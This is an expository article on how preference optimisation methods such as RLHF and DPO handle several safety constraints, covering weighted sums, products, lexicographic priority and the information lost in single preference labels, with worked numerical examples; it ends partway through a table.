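# Several safety constraints in preference optimisation, and what a single scalar loss cannot do

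## Preference training and the problem with several safety limits

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training language models on comparisons. Annotators, who may be people or models, read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like those they chose. Developers usually apply it late, after the model has learnt to predict text and to follow instructions from worked examples. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a separate model that scores responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

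Nearly all of these methods rely on a single number for each response. This is awkward for safety, which involves several criteria. A model should not leak private data, encourage self-harm or explain how to build weapons, and a developer may tolerate a different failure rate for each. In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) list bias, security, robustness, fairness and privacy as concerns beyond harmlessness. They argue that separate constraints express such a mix more naturally than a single reward.

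The safety requirement is a list of numbers, each with its own limit, while training minimises one number, the loss. Minimising a single loss can sometimes enforce several limits, but choosing sensible weights does not guarantee that it will. To see when it works and when it fails, we need to look at how the comparisons are turned into a loss.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual starting point is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability

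P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of ln 2, about 0.69, gives the response with the higher reward a two-thirds chance, and a gap of ln 6 gives it a six-sevenths chance. To learn the reward, developers look for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. They do this by minimising −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), averaged over all pairs, where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost.

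Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no prediction. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) state as a lemma that if two rewards differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, they imply the same preferences and lead to the same trained model. This doesn't matter for ranking responses, but it is a problem when a cost must stay below zero.

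The model also assumes that preferences are consistent, so if response A beats B, it will usually beat whatever B beats. In their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note that human preferences are sometimes circular because different attributes decide different comparisons. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single reward can reproduce that pattern. Considering more criteria at once gives annotators more ways to produce such a cycle.

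### The KL-penalised objective

Once developers have a reward, they could train the model only to maximise it. The model is a policy π, where π(y | x) is the probability that it answers prompt x with response y. The policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response to each prompt, which Raheja and Pochhi describe as a collapse. Training may also push the model towards odd responses on which the learned reward is unreliable.

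The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, the model as it stood before preference training:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses y sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The number β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

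This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses y, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. For any policy π, the objective at prompt x equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π is π_r, so π_r is the only policy that maximises the objective.

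Training multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. A response that the reference policy never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward. The smaller β is, the further the rewards move the trained policy from the reference policy.

The formula has two practical problems. Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, so even estimating it takes a great deal of computation. RLHF avoids this by repeatedly having the model generate responses, scoring them and adjusting the model. The formula also assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution, whereas a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can approximate only some of them. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, treat the two settings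 separately because the objective has a single peak over all distributions but may have many over network parameters.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same optimum without a separate reward model and without generating responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues derive it in three steps.

1. Take the logarithm of the formula for the optimum and solve for the reward. This gives r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
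2. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels, and with it the sum that was so expensive.
3. Fit the result to the comparisons as before, with the policy itself as the unknown. The loss on one pair is −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the log-ratio between the policy and its reference as the reward. Each training step raises the log-probability of the winning response and lowers that of the losing one, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the reinforcement-learning methods they compared it with on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

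Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) confirm in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and the KL-penalised objective have the same optimum if the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences. They also found that the KL penalty stops working if annotators always prefer one response to another. The model then needs an infinite gap between the rewards, so the optimal policy gives the losing response probability zero whatever β is. This can happen by chance in a small dataset. If 80% of annotators would favour a response, three comparisons will all favour it about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Fitting a separate reward model softens the problem because, in practice, the fitted rewards stay finite.

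### Adding the limits

Now let c₁, …, cₙ be costs, one for each safety criterion, where a higher cost means a worse offence, and let d₁, …, dₙ be the largest values the developer will accept. The constrained problem is

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[cᵢ(x, y)] ≤ dᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) study essentially this problem, with a separate limit for each safety property, in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. Not every limit has to make a model more cautious. *Safety as a Budget* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about images, caps the average probability of giving actionable help with harmful requests and separately caps the average probability of refusing benign ones, so a model can't meet both limits by refusing everything.

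These average limits bound the expected cost over prompts and responses. A per-response limit is much stricter, requiring cᵢ(x, y) ≤ dᵢ for every prompt x and every response y the policy can give. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), an early constrained method, first states the per-response limit, then replaces it with an average one because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee that every possible response meets the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes the same substitution for much the same reason.

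Replacing a limit on every response with a limit on the average changes the problem. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call a policy "critically safe" if every response has a cost of at most zero, and "expected safe" if the average does. Every critically safe policy is expected safe, but the converse is false. In their counterexample with two prompts, the responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the policy is expected safe even though the second response is unsafe.

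*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) takes an approach between these two by setting limits for each prompt. In its safety task, the probability of a refusal must exceed one threshold on every harmful prompt and stay below another on every harmless one. Good results on easy prompts can no longer make up for bad results on difficult ones, though the model may still occasionally give a bad response to any prompt.

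All of this assumes that a cost of zero means something, but comparisons alone determine costs only up to an arbitrary shift for each prompt. Dai and colleagues have annotators label each response as safe or harmful in addition to ranking it, which sets zero at the boundary between the two. Huang and colleagues instead require the trained model to beat the reference policy by a set margin, on average, on each safety property. Subtracting the reference policy's score cancels any shift that depends only on the prompt.

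### An example with four responses

Suppose a model receives a single prompt and can answer it in four ways. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/4, and β = 1. Response A is the most helpful but breaks criterion 1, for example by revealing a third person's private data. B is less helpful and breaks criterion 2, for example by giving dangerous instructions. C is safe and moderately helpful, and D is a refusal. The cost c₁ is 1 for A and 0 for the rest, and c₂ is 1 for B and 0 for the rest, so each expected cost is the probability of violating that criterion. The developer accepts a probability of at most 10% for each.

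| Response | Breaks | Reward | exp(reward) | Before training | After training without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | criterion 1 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 | 6 | 25% | 50% |
| B | criterion 2 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| C | neither | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | 2 | 25% | 16.7% |
| D (refusal) | neither | 0 | 1 | 25% | 8.3% |

The last column follows from the closed form. The four reference probabilities are equal, so the trained probabilities are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 2 : 1, and dividing by the total of 12 gives the percentages. The trained model exceeds both limits, giving response A five times as often as allowed and B two and a half times as often. Three answers in four break one criterion or the other.

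DPO reaches the same result. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and judge by helpfulness alone will prefer A to B in two thirds of comparisons and A to D in six sevenths. With enough such comparisons, the DPO optimum matches the last column of the table. For example, the difference in log-ratios between A and B is ln(0.50/0.25) − ln(0.25/0.25) = ln 2, which equals the gap between their rewards.

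Turning up the KL penalty does not help. A has the highest reward, so no value of β brings it below the 25% it started with. Yet policies within both limits certainly exist: always answering C is one, and always refusing is another. Wachi and colleagues make the general point that a developer who does not care about usefulness can easily obtain a cautious policy. The difficulty lies in finding the best policy among those that meet the limits. (Under per-response limits of zero on both costs, A and B would have to disappear altogether.)

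### Scalarisation, Pareto-optimality and reduction

Scalarisation is any rule that turns several scores into one number. The weighted sum is the linear case. Li and colleagues use it for the goals they are willing to trade against each other, with weights that add up to one, and set a threshold for each of the remaining goals. Scalarisation can also happen earlier, before any limit applies. An alignment example in *MultiRisk* (2025) has three constraints, two on harmfulness and one on uncertainty. The first harmfulness score is the average of the separate probabilities that a response contains material on violent crime, on indiscriminate weapons and on self-harm.

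A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. A method guaranteed to produce a Pareto-optimal policy may still produce one that breaks the safety limits. In the example, suppose we compare policies on the KL-penalised objective and the two violation rates. The policy trained without limits is Pareto-optimal because every other policy has a lower objective, yet it breaks both limits. Always refusing meets both limits but is not Pareto-optimal, because always answering C also has violation rates of zero and has a better objective (−0.69 against −1.39).

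A reduction solves one problem by solving another. The constrained problem here is reducible if solving some problem with a single scalar objective and no limits also solves it. The natural candidate subtracts each limited quantity from the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier, and trains on the result. This can fail when the multipliers are fixed in advance, and Wachi and colleagues use the name "scalarization fallacy" for fixing the multiplier and treating the problem as unconstrained. Huang and colleagues show that the optimal multipliers do work for limits on averages, provided that some policy stays strictly within every limit. Reductions therefore differ in how much one must know about the constrained problem before writing down the scalar one.

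## What a single reward can and cannot say about several criteria

The simplest scalarisation is the weighted sum. Suppose s₁(y), …, sₙ(y) score a response y on n criteria, where higher is better. The combined reward is

S(y) = w₁s₁(y) + … + wₙsₙ(y), with no weight below zero.

A single reward can combine several criteria in a weighted sum, subtracting those where a lower score is better. The weights fix how much gain on one criterion offsets a loss on another. If privacy has weight 2 and helpfulness weight 1, a gain of 0.2 on helpfulness offsets a loss of 0.1 on privacy, whether the privacy score was nearly perfect or already very poor.

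A weighted sum is reasonable for criteria such as brevity and detail, where most people would accept a little less of one for a little more of the other, but it is harder to defend for safety. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that weighted sums treat safety and legal requirements as interchangeable with helpfulness, so a high enough helpfulness score can offset a severe violation.

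How much a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another depends on their scales. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), which deals with AI agents that search for information, adds a bonus for good retrieval to a score for the final answer. Both run from 0 to 1, and the bonus has a weight of 0.25, so a fully correct answer always outranks a completely wrong one. But when two answers' scores differ by less than 0.25, the bonus can reverse their ranking. An answer scoring 0.6 with perfect retrieval gets 0.85 in total and beats an answer scoring 0.8 with no useful retrieval.

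Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to comparisons produces rewards with no upper bound, so they have no such guarantee. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, count calibration among the main unsolved problems of the field. Anyone who combines several objectives has to put them on a relative scale, and a badly chosen scale lets one objective dominate the rest.

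### Whether weighted sums miss good policies

Critics also say that weighted sums cannot find some of the best compromises. On a graph with one axis for each criterion, each policy is a point, and the Pareto-optimal policies form a boundary called the Pareto front. If part of the front curves inward, no choice of weights will select a policy on that part. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this to argue against single rewards in general, and Bao and colleagues apply the argument to language models.

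The geometry is right, but whether the front can have a dent depends on which policies are available. The expected score of a policy π on criterion i is

Vᵢ(π) = Σ π(y | x) · sᵢ(y), summed over all responses y.

Each expected score is linear in the probabilities π(y | x). If a weighted coin toss decides which of two policies answers each prompt, the result is a third policy whose expected scores lie on the straight line between those of the first two. So if the developer allows every randomised policy, the set of achievable expected scores contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. This means the set is convex, so its outer boundary has no dents.

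*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves the corresponding result for reinforcement learning, where a policy takes a series of actions. With randomised policies, the achievable values form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape with finitely many corners. Every point on the boundary of such a shape lies on a line or plane that has the entire shape on one side. The direction perpendicular to that line or plane gives a set of weights under which no achievable point has a higher weighted sum. Pareto-optimal policies lie on the boundary, so each one maximises some weighted sum.

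Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which we score on privacy and on the handling of self-harm. Response P scores (1, 0), Q scores (0, 1) and R scores (0.4, 0.4). With a weight of w on privacy and 1 − w on self-harm, P gets w, Q gets 1 − w, and R gets 0.4 whatever w is. The larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so no weighted sum ranks R first. Neither P nor Q beats R on both criteria, so R is Pareto-optimal if the model must always give the same response. In that case, the critics are right that weighted sums can fail to select a Pareto-optimal response.

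If the model randomises, giving P half the time and Q half the time, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which is better than R on both criteria. R is then no longer Pareto-optimal, so it was correct for the weighted sum to exclude it, at least if average scores are what matters. But every response from this model fails one of the two criteria completely. A person in crisis who receives P gains nothing from the careful answer Q that someone else received. If the developer wants at least 0.3 on both criteria every time, only R meets that requirement. Changing the weights would not fix this, because the problem comes from averaging.

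Bao and colleagues state the common claim without the condition on policies. They add that maximising a scalar can reach only points on the convex hull of the achievable set (the smallest convex set that contains it). That is true of weighted sums, but when all randomised policies are available, the achievable set is already convex, so this restriction excludes no achievable points.

Language models normally sample their responses, so their policies are usually randomised. The claim is stronger when a developer runs a model deterministically, always taking the most probable next word. It may also hold for a network of limited size, although choosing at random between two trained networks restores the missing mixtures. With many prompts, the dents tend to fill in even without randomness. For example, a model that always answers one prompt with P and another, equally common prompt with Q also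 averages (0.5, 0.5).

### Finding the right weights

Even when suitable weights exist, a developer may not be able to get the policy they want by setting them. At w = 0.5, P and Q tie, and so does every mixture of the two. At w = 0.51 the best policy always gives P, and at w = 0.49 it always gives Q, so weights alone can't select a 70:30 mixture. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which any weighted sum reaches its maximum at a corner of the achievable set and the other Pareto-optimal points are mixtures of corners. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) also notes that, when policies can be mixed, those found with weighted sums are enough to construct all the Pareto-optimal ones. The developer must then do the mixing as a separate step from setting the weights.

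The KL penalty changes this, because it leaves exactly one best policy for each set of weights. Suppose the reference policy gives P, Q and R equal probability and β = 0.1. With equal weights, the best policy produces P and Q 42% of the time each and R 16% of the time. The ratio of P to Q is exp((2w − 1)/β), where w is the weight on privacy, so a w of about 0.54 gives the 70:30 ratio, and a w of 0.6 makes P more than seven times as common as Q.

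In practice nobody has such a formula, because there are too many possible responses to count and their scores are not known in advance. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, warn that results can change in a highly non-linear way as the weights change. In their work on preventing side effects, they found that for some problems, tuning a single-objective agent to a safe policy took far more time and effort than tuning a multi-objective one. Lagrange multipliers are also weights, but the limits determine their values, so the developer doesn't have to guess them.

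### Strict priority

A developer may want safety to come first, with no exchange rate between it and helpfulness, so that helpfulness only decides between responses that are equally safe. This is called a lexicographic order because words in a dictionary are ordered the same way, with second letters mattering only when the first letters match. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues cite it as a preference that no scalar can represent.

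Their claim rests on a result that the economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954. *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (Mandler, 2020) gives the modern statement. If both scores can take any non-negative real value, no function u, whether a weighted sum or any other formula, can assign a real number to each pair of scores so that the lexicographically preferred pair always gets the higher number.

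The usual proof is short. Suppose such a function u(s, h) existed, with s for safety and h for helpfulness.

1. For any safety score s, the pair (s, 1) is better than (s, 0), so there is a gap between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). Every such gap contains a fraction.
2. If s′ is greater than s, even (s′, 0) is better than (s, 1). The gaps for different safety scores therefore never overlap, and each contains a different fraction.
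3. That would give every real number its own fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

Standard utility theory rules out this case by assumption. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) lists an "Archimedean axiom" among the conditions that guarantee a single utility function. The axiom means, roughly, that no criterion is infinitely more important than another. Without it, one needs an ordered list of utility functions. Mandler cites John Chipman's 1960 theorem that such a list can represent any preference. Two functions are enough to put safety before helpfulness.

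Debreu's argument needs a continuum of safety scores. If safety takes only finitely many values, a large weight does the job. Let δ be the smallest gap between two safety levels and H the range of the helpfulness score. Then

u(s, h) = M·s + h, with M greater than H/δ,

puts responses in exactly the lexicographic order. With safety levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 and helpfulness between 0 and 1, M = 3 is enough. The most helpful unsafe response gets 1, while the least helpful borderline one gets 1.5.

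Computers store numbers with limited precision, so every real reward model has finitely many safety scores and the impossibility never strictly applies. But if the safety score moves in steps of 0.001, M must be above 1,000, and a difference of 0.001 in safety then outweighs the entire range of helpfulness, even though such a difference is probably noise in the scoring model. This is a defect of strict priority itself, since applying the rule directly to the two scores would cause the same problem. Coarse labels such as "safe", "borderline" and "unsafe" largely avoid it.

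Ranking policies is harder than ranking responses, because the probability of a violation varies continuously even when each response is either safe or unsafe. With a violation penalty of M = 1,000, raising that probability by 0.0001 lowers the expected reward by 0.1, which a gain of 0.2 in average helpfulness outweighs. No finite M gives safety strict priority over helpfulness across all policies. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* represents such preferences with vectors of expected utilities, compared one entry at a time in order of priority.

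A large enough weight still works if the aim is only to find the best policy among finitely many responses, but the KL penalty keeps some probability on responses that break a criterion. In the earlier example with four responses, A and B each broke a criterion and together made up 75% of the trained model's output. Subtracting 5 from both their rewards reduces their combined share to about 2%, and subtracting 10 reduces it to about 0.014%. No finite subtraction reduces it to zero.

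### Products, minimums and pass marks

Developers can combine the scores on several criteria into a scalar reward by adding them, multiplying them, taking the lowest one or requiring a pass mark on each. The table compares two responses judged on five criteria.

| Rule | Five scores of 0.9 | Four scores of 1 and one of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
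| Pass mark of 0.7 on every criterion | pass | fail |

The response with the weak spot ranks higher under the average and, narrowly, under the product, while the consistent response ranks higher under the minimum and the pass mark.

Five scores of 0.9 have a product of 0.59 and a minimum of 0.9, and either can be a sensible overall score. Suppose each score is the probability that a judge would pass the response on that criterion. The product is the chance of passing all five if the judgements are independent, and the minimum is that chance if the failures always coincide. If the failures never coincide, the chance is 0.5. The product also shrinks as criteria are added. Ten scores of 0.9 give 0.35, so a developer who sets a pass mark on the product has to revise it whenever someone adds a criterion.

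The minimum does not have that problem, but it rewards improvement only in the lowest score. Williams (2024) warns in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* that the minimum may make a model too cautious. A softer version averages the scores, weighting each score s in proportion to exp(−s/T), so low scores count most. A small T makes it behave like the minimum, and a large T like an ordinary average.

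With rules like these, it matters whether we apply the rule to each response and then average the results, or average each criterion's scores first and then apply the rule. Under the minimum rule, P and Q each get 0 and R gets 0.4, so if we apply the rule to each response, the best policy always gives R. But if we average each criterion's scores over many responses first, a policy that gives P and Q equally often gets a minimum of 0.5 and beats R. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley call the first quantity the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return. They count it as a drawback that an agent that receives only a ready-made scalar can optimise only the first.

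Computing a non-linear reward for each response may help with safety. Such a reward can pick out R, which no weighted sum could do, and it penalises a response that fails badly on one criterion, regardless of the model's other responses.

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley raise two more difficulties for tasks with many steps. A pass mark on a running total can only be checked at the end, so the agent gets very little feedback along the way. The agent must also track its totals so far, because the right next step may depend on them. Both difficulties matter more for agents that carry out long tasks than in ordinary RLHF, where they matter little because the model writes one answer and receives one score for it.

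A threshold can also be too rigid. Smith and colleagues tested agents on BreakableBottles, a toy problem in which the agent must perform a task while avoiding damage. One design pursued safety up to a threshold and only then pursued performance. Another used a curve that magnified losses and gave diminishing returns on gains, and it solved the problem more quickly. The result comes from one small environment, but it shows that a rule can be conservative without a sharp cut-off.

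### Adding up log-probabilities

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) derives a combination rule from the goal that a response should be good on every criterion at once. A response counts as good on criterion i if annotators would prefer it to a chosen benchmark response, which for harmlessness might be a stock refusal. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they prefer response y is σ(rᵢ(y) − bᵢ), where rᵢ(y) is its reward and bᵢ is the benchmark's reward for the same prompt, so any constant added to both rewards cancels.

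Ideally, training would multiply the reference probability of each response by the probability that the response is good on all counts. Since the KL-penalised objective multiplies it by exp(reward/β), setting β = 1 achieves this if the reward is the logarithm of that probability. If the judgements on different criteria are independent once we fix the prompt and the response, that logarithm is a sum:

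u(y) = log σ(r₁(y) − b₁) + … + log σ(rₙ(y) − bₙ).

This is the logarithm of a product of probabilities, so it ranks responses as the product does. Wang and colleagues give an example with two criteria. One response would beat the benchmark with probability 0.9 on each criterion, and another with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw Bradley–Terry rewards have the same total, so training on the plain sum favours neither. The products are 0.81 and about 0.45, so training on the log-probabilities favours the balanced response by a factor of about 1.8.

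The same transformation also reduces the gain from raising a score that is already high. Raising the probability of beating the benchmark from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a response about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. No term in the sum can exceed zero, which limits how far an excellent score on one criterion can offset poor scores on others. Well below the benchmark, however, log σ(z) is close to z, so two poor scores trade off against each other almost exactly as they would in a plain sum. The choice of benchmark therefore has much of the effect that weights have in an ordinary sum.

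Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared it with weighted sums of the raw rewards, trying weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the best. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both criteria. The transformed rewards produced more wins at a given distance from the starting model. This advantage appeared even when the models had moved only a little and had little scope to exploit flaws in the reward models, so they credit it to the combination rule. The advantage was much larger when the models had moved further.

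The measure of success matched the new rule's goal, which favours the rule, but a developer who needed both criteria met would choose the same measure. The independence assumption is more worrying. Separate reward models estimate how often a response passes each test but not how often it passes all of them together. With five or ten related safety criteria, the actual rate of passing them all could be far from the rate calculated by assuming independence.

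Williams found much less difference between rules for combining scores. He trained separate preference models for 12 principles, including factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, using judgements from GPT-3.5-Turbo. He then combined their scores in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and a geometric mean. All seven did better than a single preference model. On GPT-2-medium, a small model, the differences between combinations in GPT-4-Turbo's evaluations were within noise.

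The choice of rule may still matter for safety. Scores on some of the principles were strongly correlated, and when scores rise and fall together, any sensible rule will give a similar ranking. The rules disagree most about responses that do well overall but fail badly on one principle, and a test of general preference over ordinary conversations may contain few of those.

### How two developers combined safety and helpfulness

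For Llama 2, a family of open-weight models released in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. It used the safety score as the reward if the prompt belonged to a set marked as safety-related or if the response's safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On prompts outside that set, helpfulness therefore could not make up for a safety score below 0.15, and a response that reached 0.15 got no extra reward for being safer.

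A switch like this can give the safer of two responses a lower reward. Suppose one response to an ordinary prompt has a safety score of 0.14, which becomes its reward. A second response scores 0.16 on safety but only 0.05 on helpfulness, so its reward is 0.05. A strict priority rule would never do this, because it would rank every response that passes the safety threshold above every response that fails.

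OpenAI later chose a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models had learnt to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. The new training judges the response instead. A safety score s runs from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance with the content policy, a helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1, and the reward is

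r = h · s.

Because the reward is the product of helpfulness (h) and safety (s), a severe violation gets zero reward, however useful it is. Helpfulness can come from doing what the user asked or, when the model should not do it, from offering safe alternatives and a clear explanation. The design needs this second kind because, without it, a bare refusal with h = 0 would get the same reward as detailed instructions for a weapon with s = 0.

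When the scores are multiplied, greater helpfulness can still make up for some loss of safety. A borderline response with s = 0.5 and h = 1 gets a reward of 0.5, more than a fully compliant response with h = 0.4. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to policy, but the formula makes safety an absolute requirement only when the safety score is zero.

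The main experiment compared a new model with one trained to refuse, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models differed only in their safety training. An automated grader judged the new model safer on dual-use prompts, where the information could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe responses scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

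Yuan and colleagues also found that the remaining failures tended to be milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained with refusals. Those two models differ in many other ways, so the difference can't be attributed to the safety training alone. In the controlled comparison, the new model was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the additional failures were probably less serious.

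These results are good evidence for the method as a whole, but little evidence for multiplication in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once. Before the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI also trained the new model on worked examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a partial answer within safe limits, and a refusal with alternatives. The experiment did not test a weighted sum of the same two scores, which might have done as well.

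Other developers and researchers have pursued similar aims without the formula. Yuan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes preferring responses that are within policy and more helpful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on improving safe responses, though its own method keeps the boundary between answering and refusing and tries to make refusals more constructive.

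### The dispute over whether reward is enough

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising one reward in a rich environment could produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still needs to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and protect them from rivals. The paper also cites AlphaZero, which learnt Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. AlphaZero discovered new openings and new tactics from this single reward, though earlier researchers had treated the two as separate problems.

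"Reward is enough" discusses multiple objectives only briefly. It says that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. It favours a general method over specialised ones, including multi-objective learning, because a solution to a specialised problem does not usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that vector rewards are more general, because a single reward is a vector with one entry. A method that handles vectors therefore handles scalars too, but the reverse is not true. They also raise the objections about dents in the Pareto front and strict priority. They argue that an agent that sees each score separately can learn in advance how to act under different priorities and switch as soon as those priorities change, whereas an agent that has seen only the total would have to learn again. They accept that a scalar is enough for some abilities, such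 as imitation and acquiring knowledge.

For language models, the objection about dents is the weakest, because it does not apply to average scores if the model can randomise freely. In theory, a scalar cannot always express strict priority, but it can when the task is to rank responses and the safety labels are coarse. The argument from flexibility is stronger, because a developer with separate scores can see which one to adjust if a law changes or a limit turns out to be too loose. Williams notes that changing the rule for combining scores does not require new preference models, though the language model still needs more training.

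A commenter on the essay by Smith and colleagues suggested that much of this is a matter of naming, because once a rule S turns a vector V into a number, the agent is maximising the single objective S(V). The commenter still saw two advantages in keeping the vector, since people can inspect it and can change S while the system is running. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley agree that their agents also eventually reduce the vector to a number, but the agent does this internally, after learning from the separate scores. They acknowledge that this approach usually takes more computation and that its algorithms are less mature.

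The two camps are also answering somewhat different questions. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from the older "reward hypothesis", which says that rewards can represent all goals. Theirs concerns the abilities that emerge from pursuing any one of many rewards. A model could acquire all of those abilities while maximising a reward that tolerates leaks of private data. Silver and colleagues do say that, in principle, one can choose a reward to induce any behaviour (some tasks with many steps are an exception for the usual kinds of reward). But a developer with several safety limits generally knows the limits and not the behaviour that best satisfies them, so they cannot simply write down the reward that would produce it.

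## What is lost when judgements on several criteria become one label

The rules for combining scores in the previous section need a separate score for each criterion. Often these scores don't exist, because annotators have already combined their judgements into one label. Suppose an annotator compares a useful answer that mentions a neighbour's medical history with a vaguer one that does not, and marks the vaguer one as better. The dataset keeps the prompt, the two answers and the label. It does not record whether privacy was the reason for the choice, or whether the annotator even noticed the medical history.

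### Different costs, same labels

Suppose annotators weigh every criterion carefully and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with an overall reward equal to helpfulness minus a privacy penalty and a self-harm penalty. Here are two sets of scores for the same three responses.

| Response | First case: helpfulness, privacy cost, self-harm cost | Second case: helpfulness, privacy cost, self-harm cost | Overall reward in both cases |
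|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Z | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 0 |

In both cases, annotators prefer X to Y 50% of the time, and prefer each of them to Z 73% of the time. If the developer allows a privacy cost of at most 1, X is forbidden in the first case and Z in the second, but the labels are the same. Collecting more labels only makes the estimates of these percentages more precise.

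For m responses to a prompt, the labels determine at most m − 1 independent differences in reward, but each response has n costs and a helpfulness score, which makes (n + 1)m unknowns. Outside information can help. For example, a developer with privacy and self-harm scores from separate classifiers can use the labels to estimate how much weight annotators gave to each, but the information that separates the criteria then comes from the classifiers.

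Pooling labels from annotators who each judged a single criterion causes the same problem. Suppose half judge helpfulness, half judge privacy, and one response is more helpful than the other but leaks private information. The labels split evenly whether the leak is trivial or ruinous. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always rank responses by their average utility across the criteria.

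### A circle of preferences

Some sets of labels fit no reward at all. Take three new responses, A, B and C, and three criteria that rank them differently.

| Criterion | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Self-harm | B, C, A | B | B | C |
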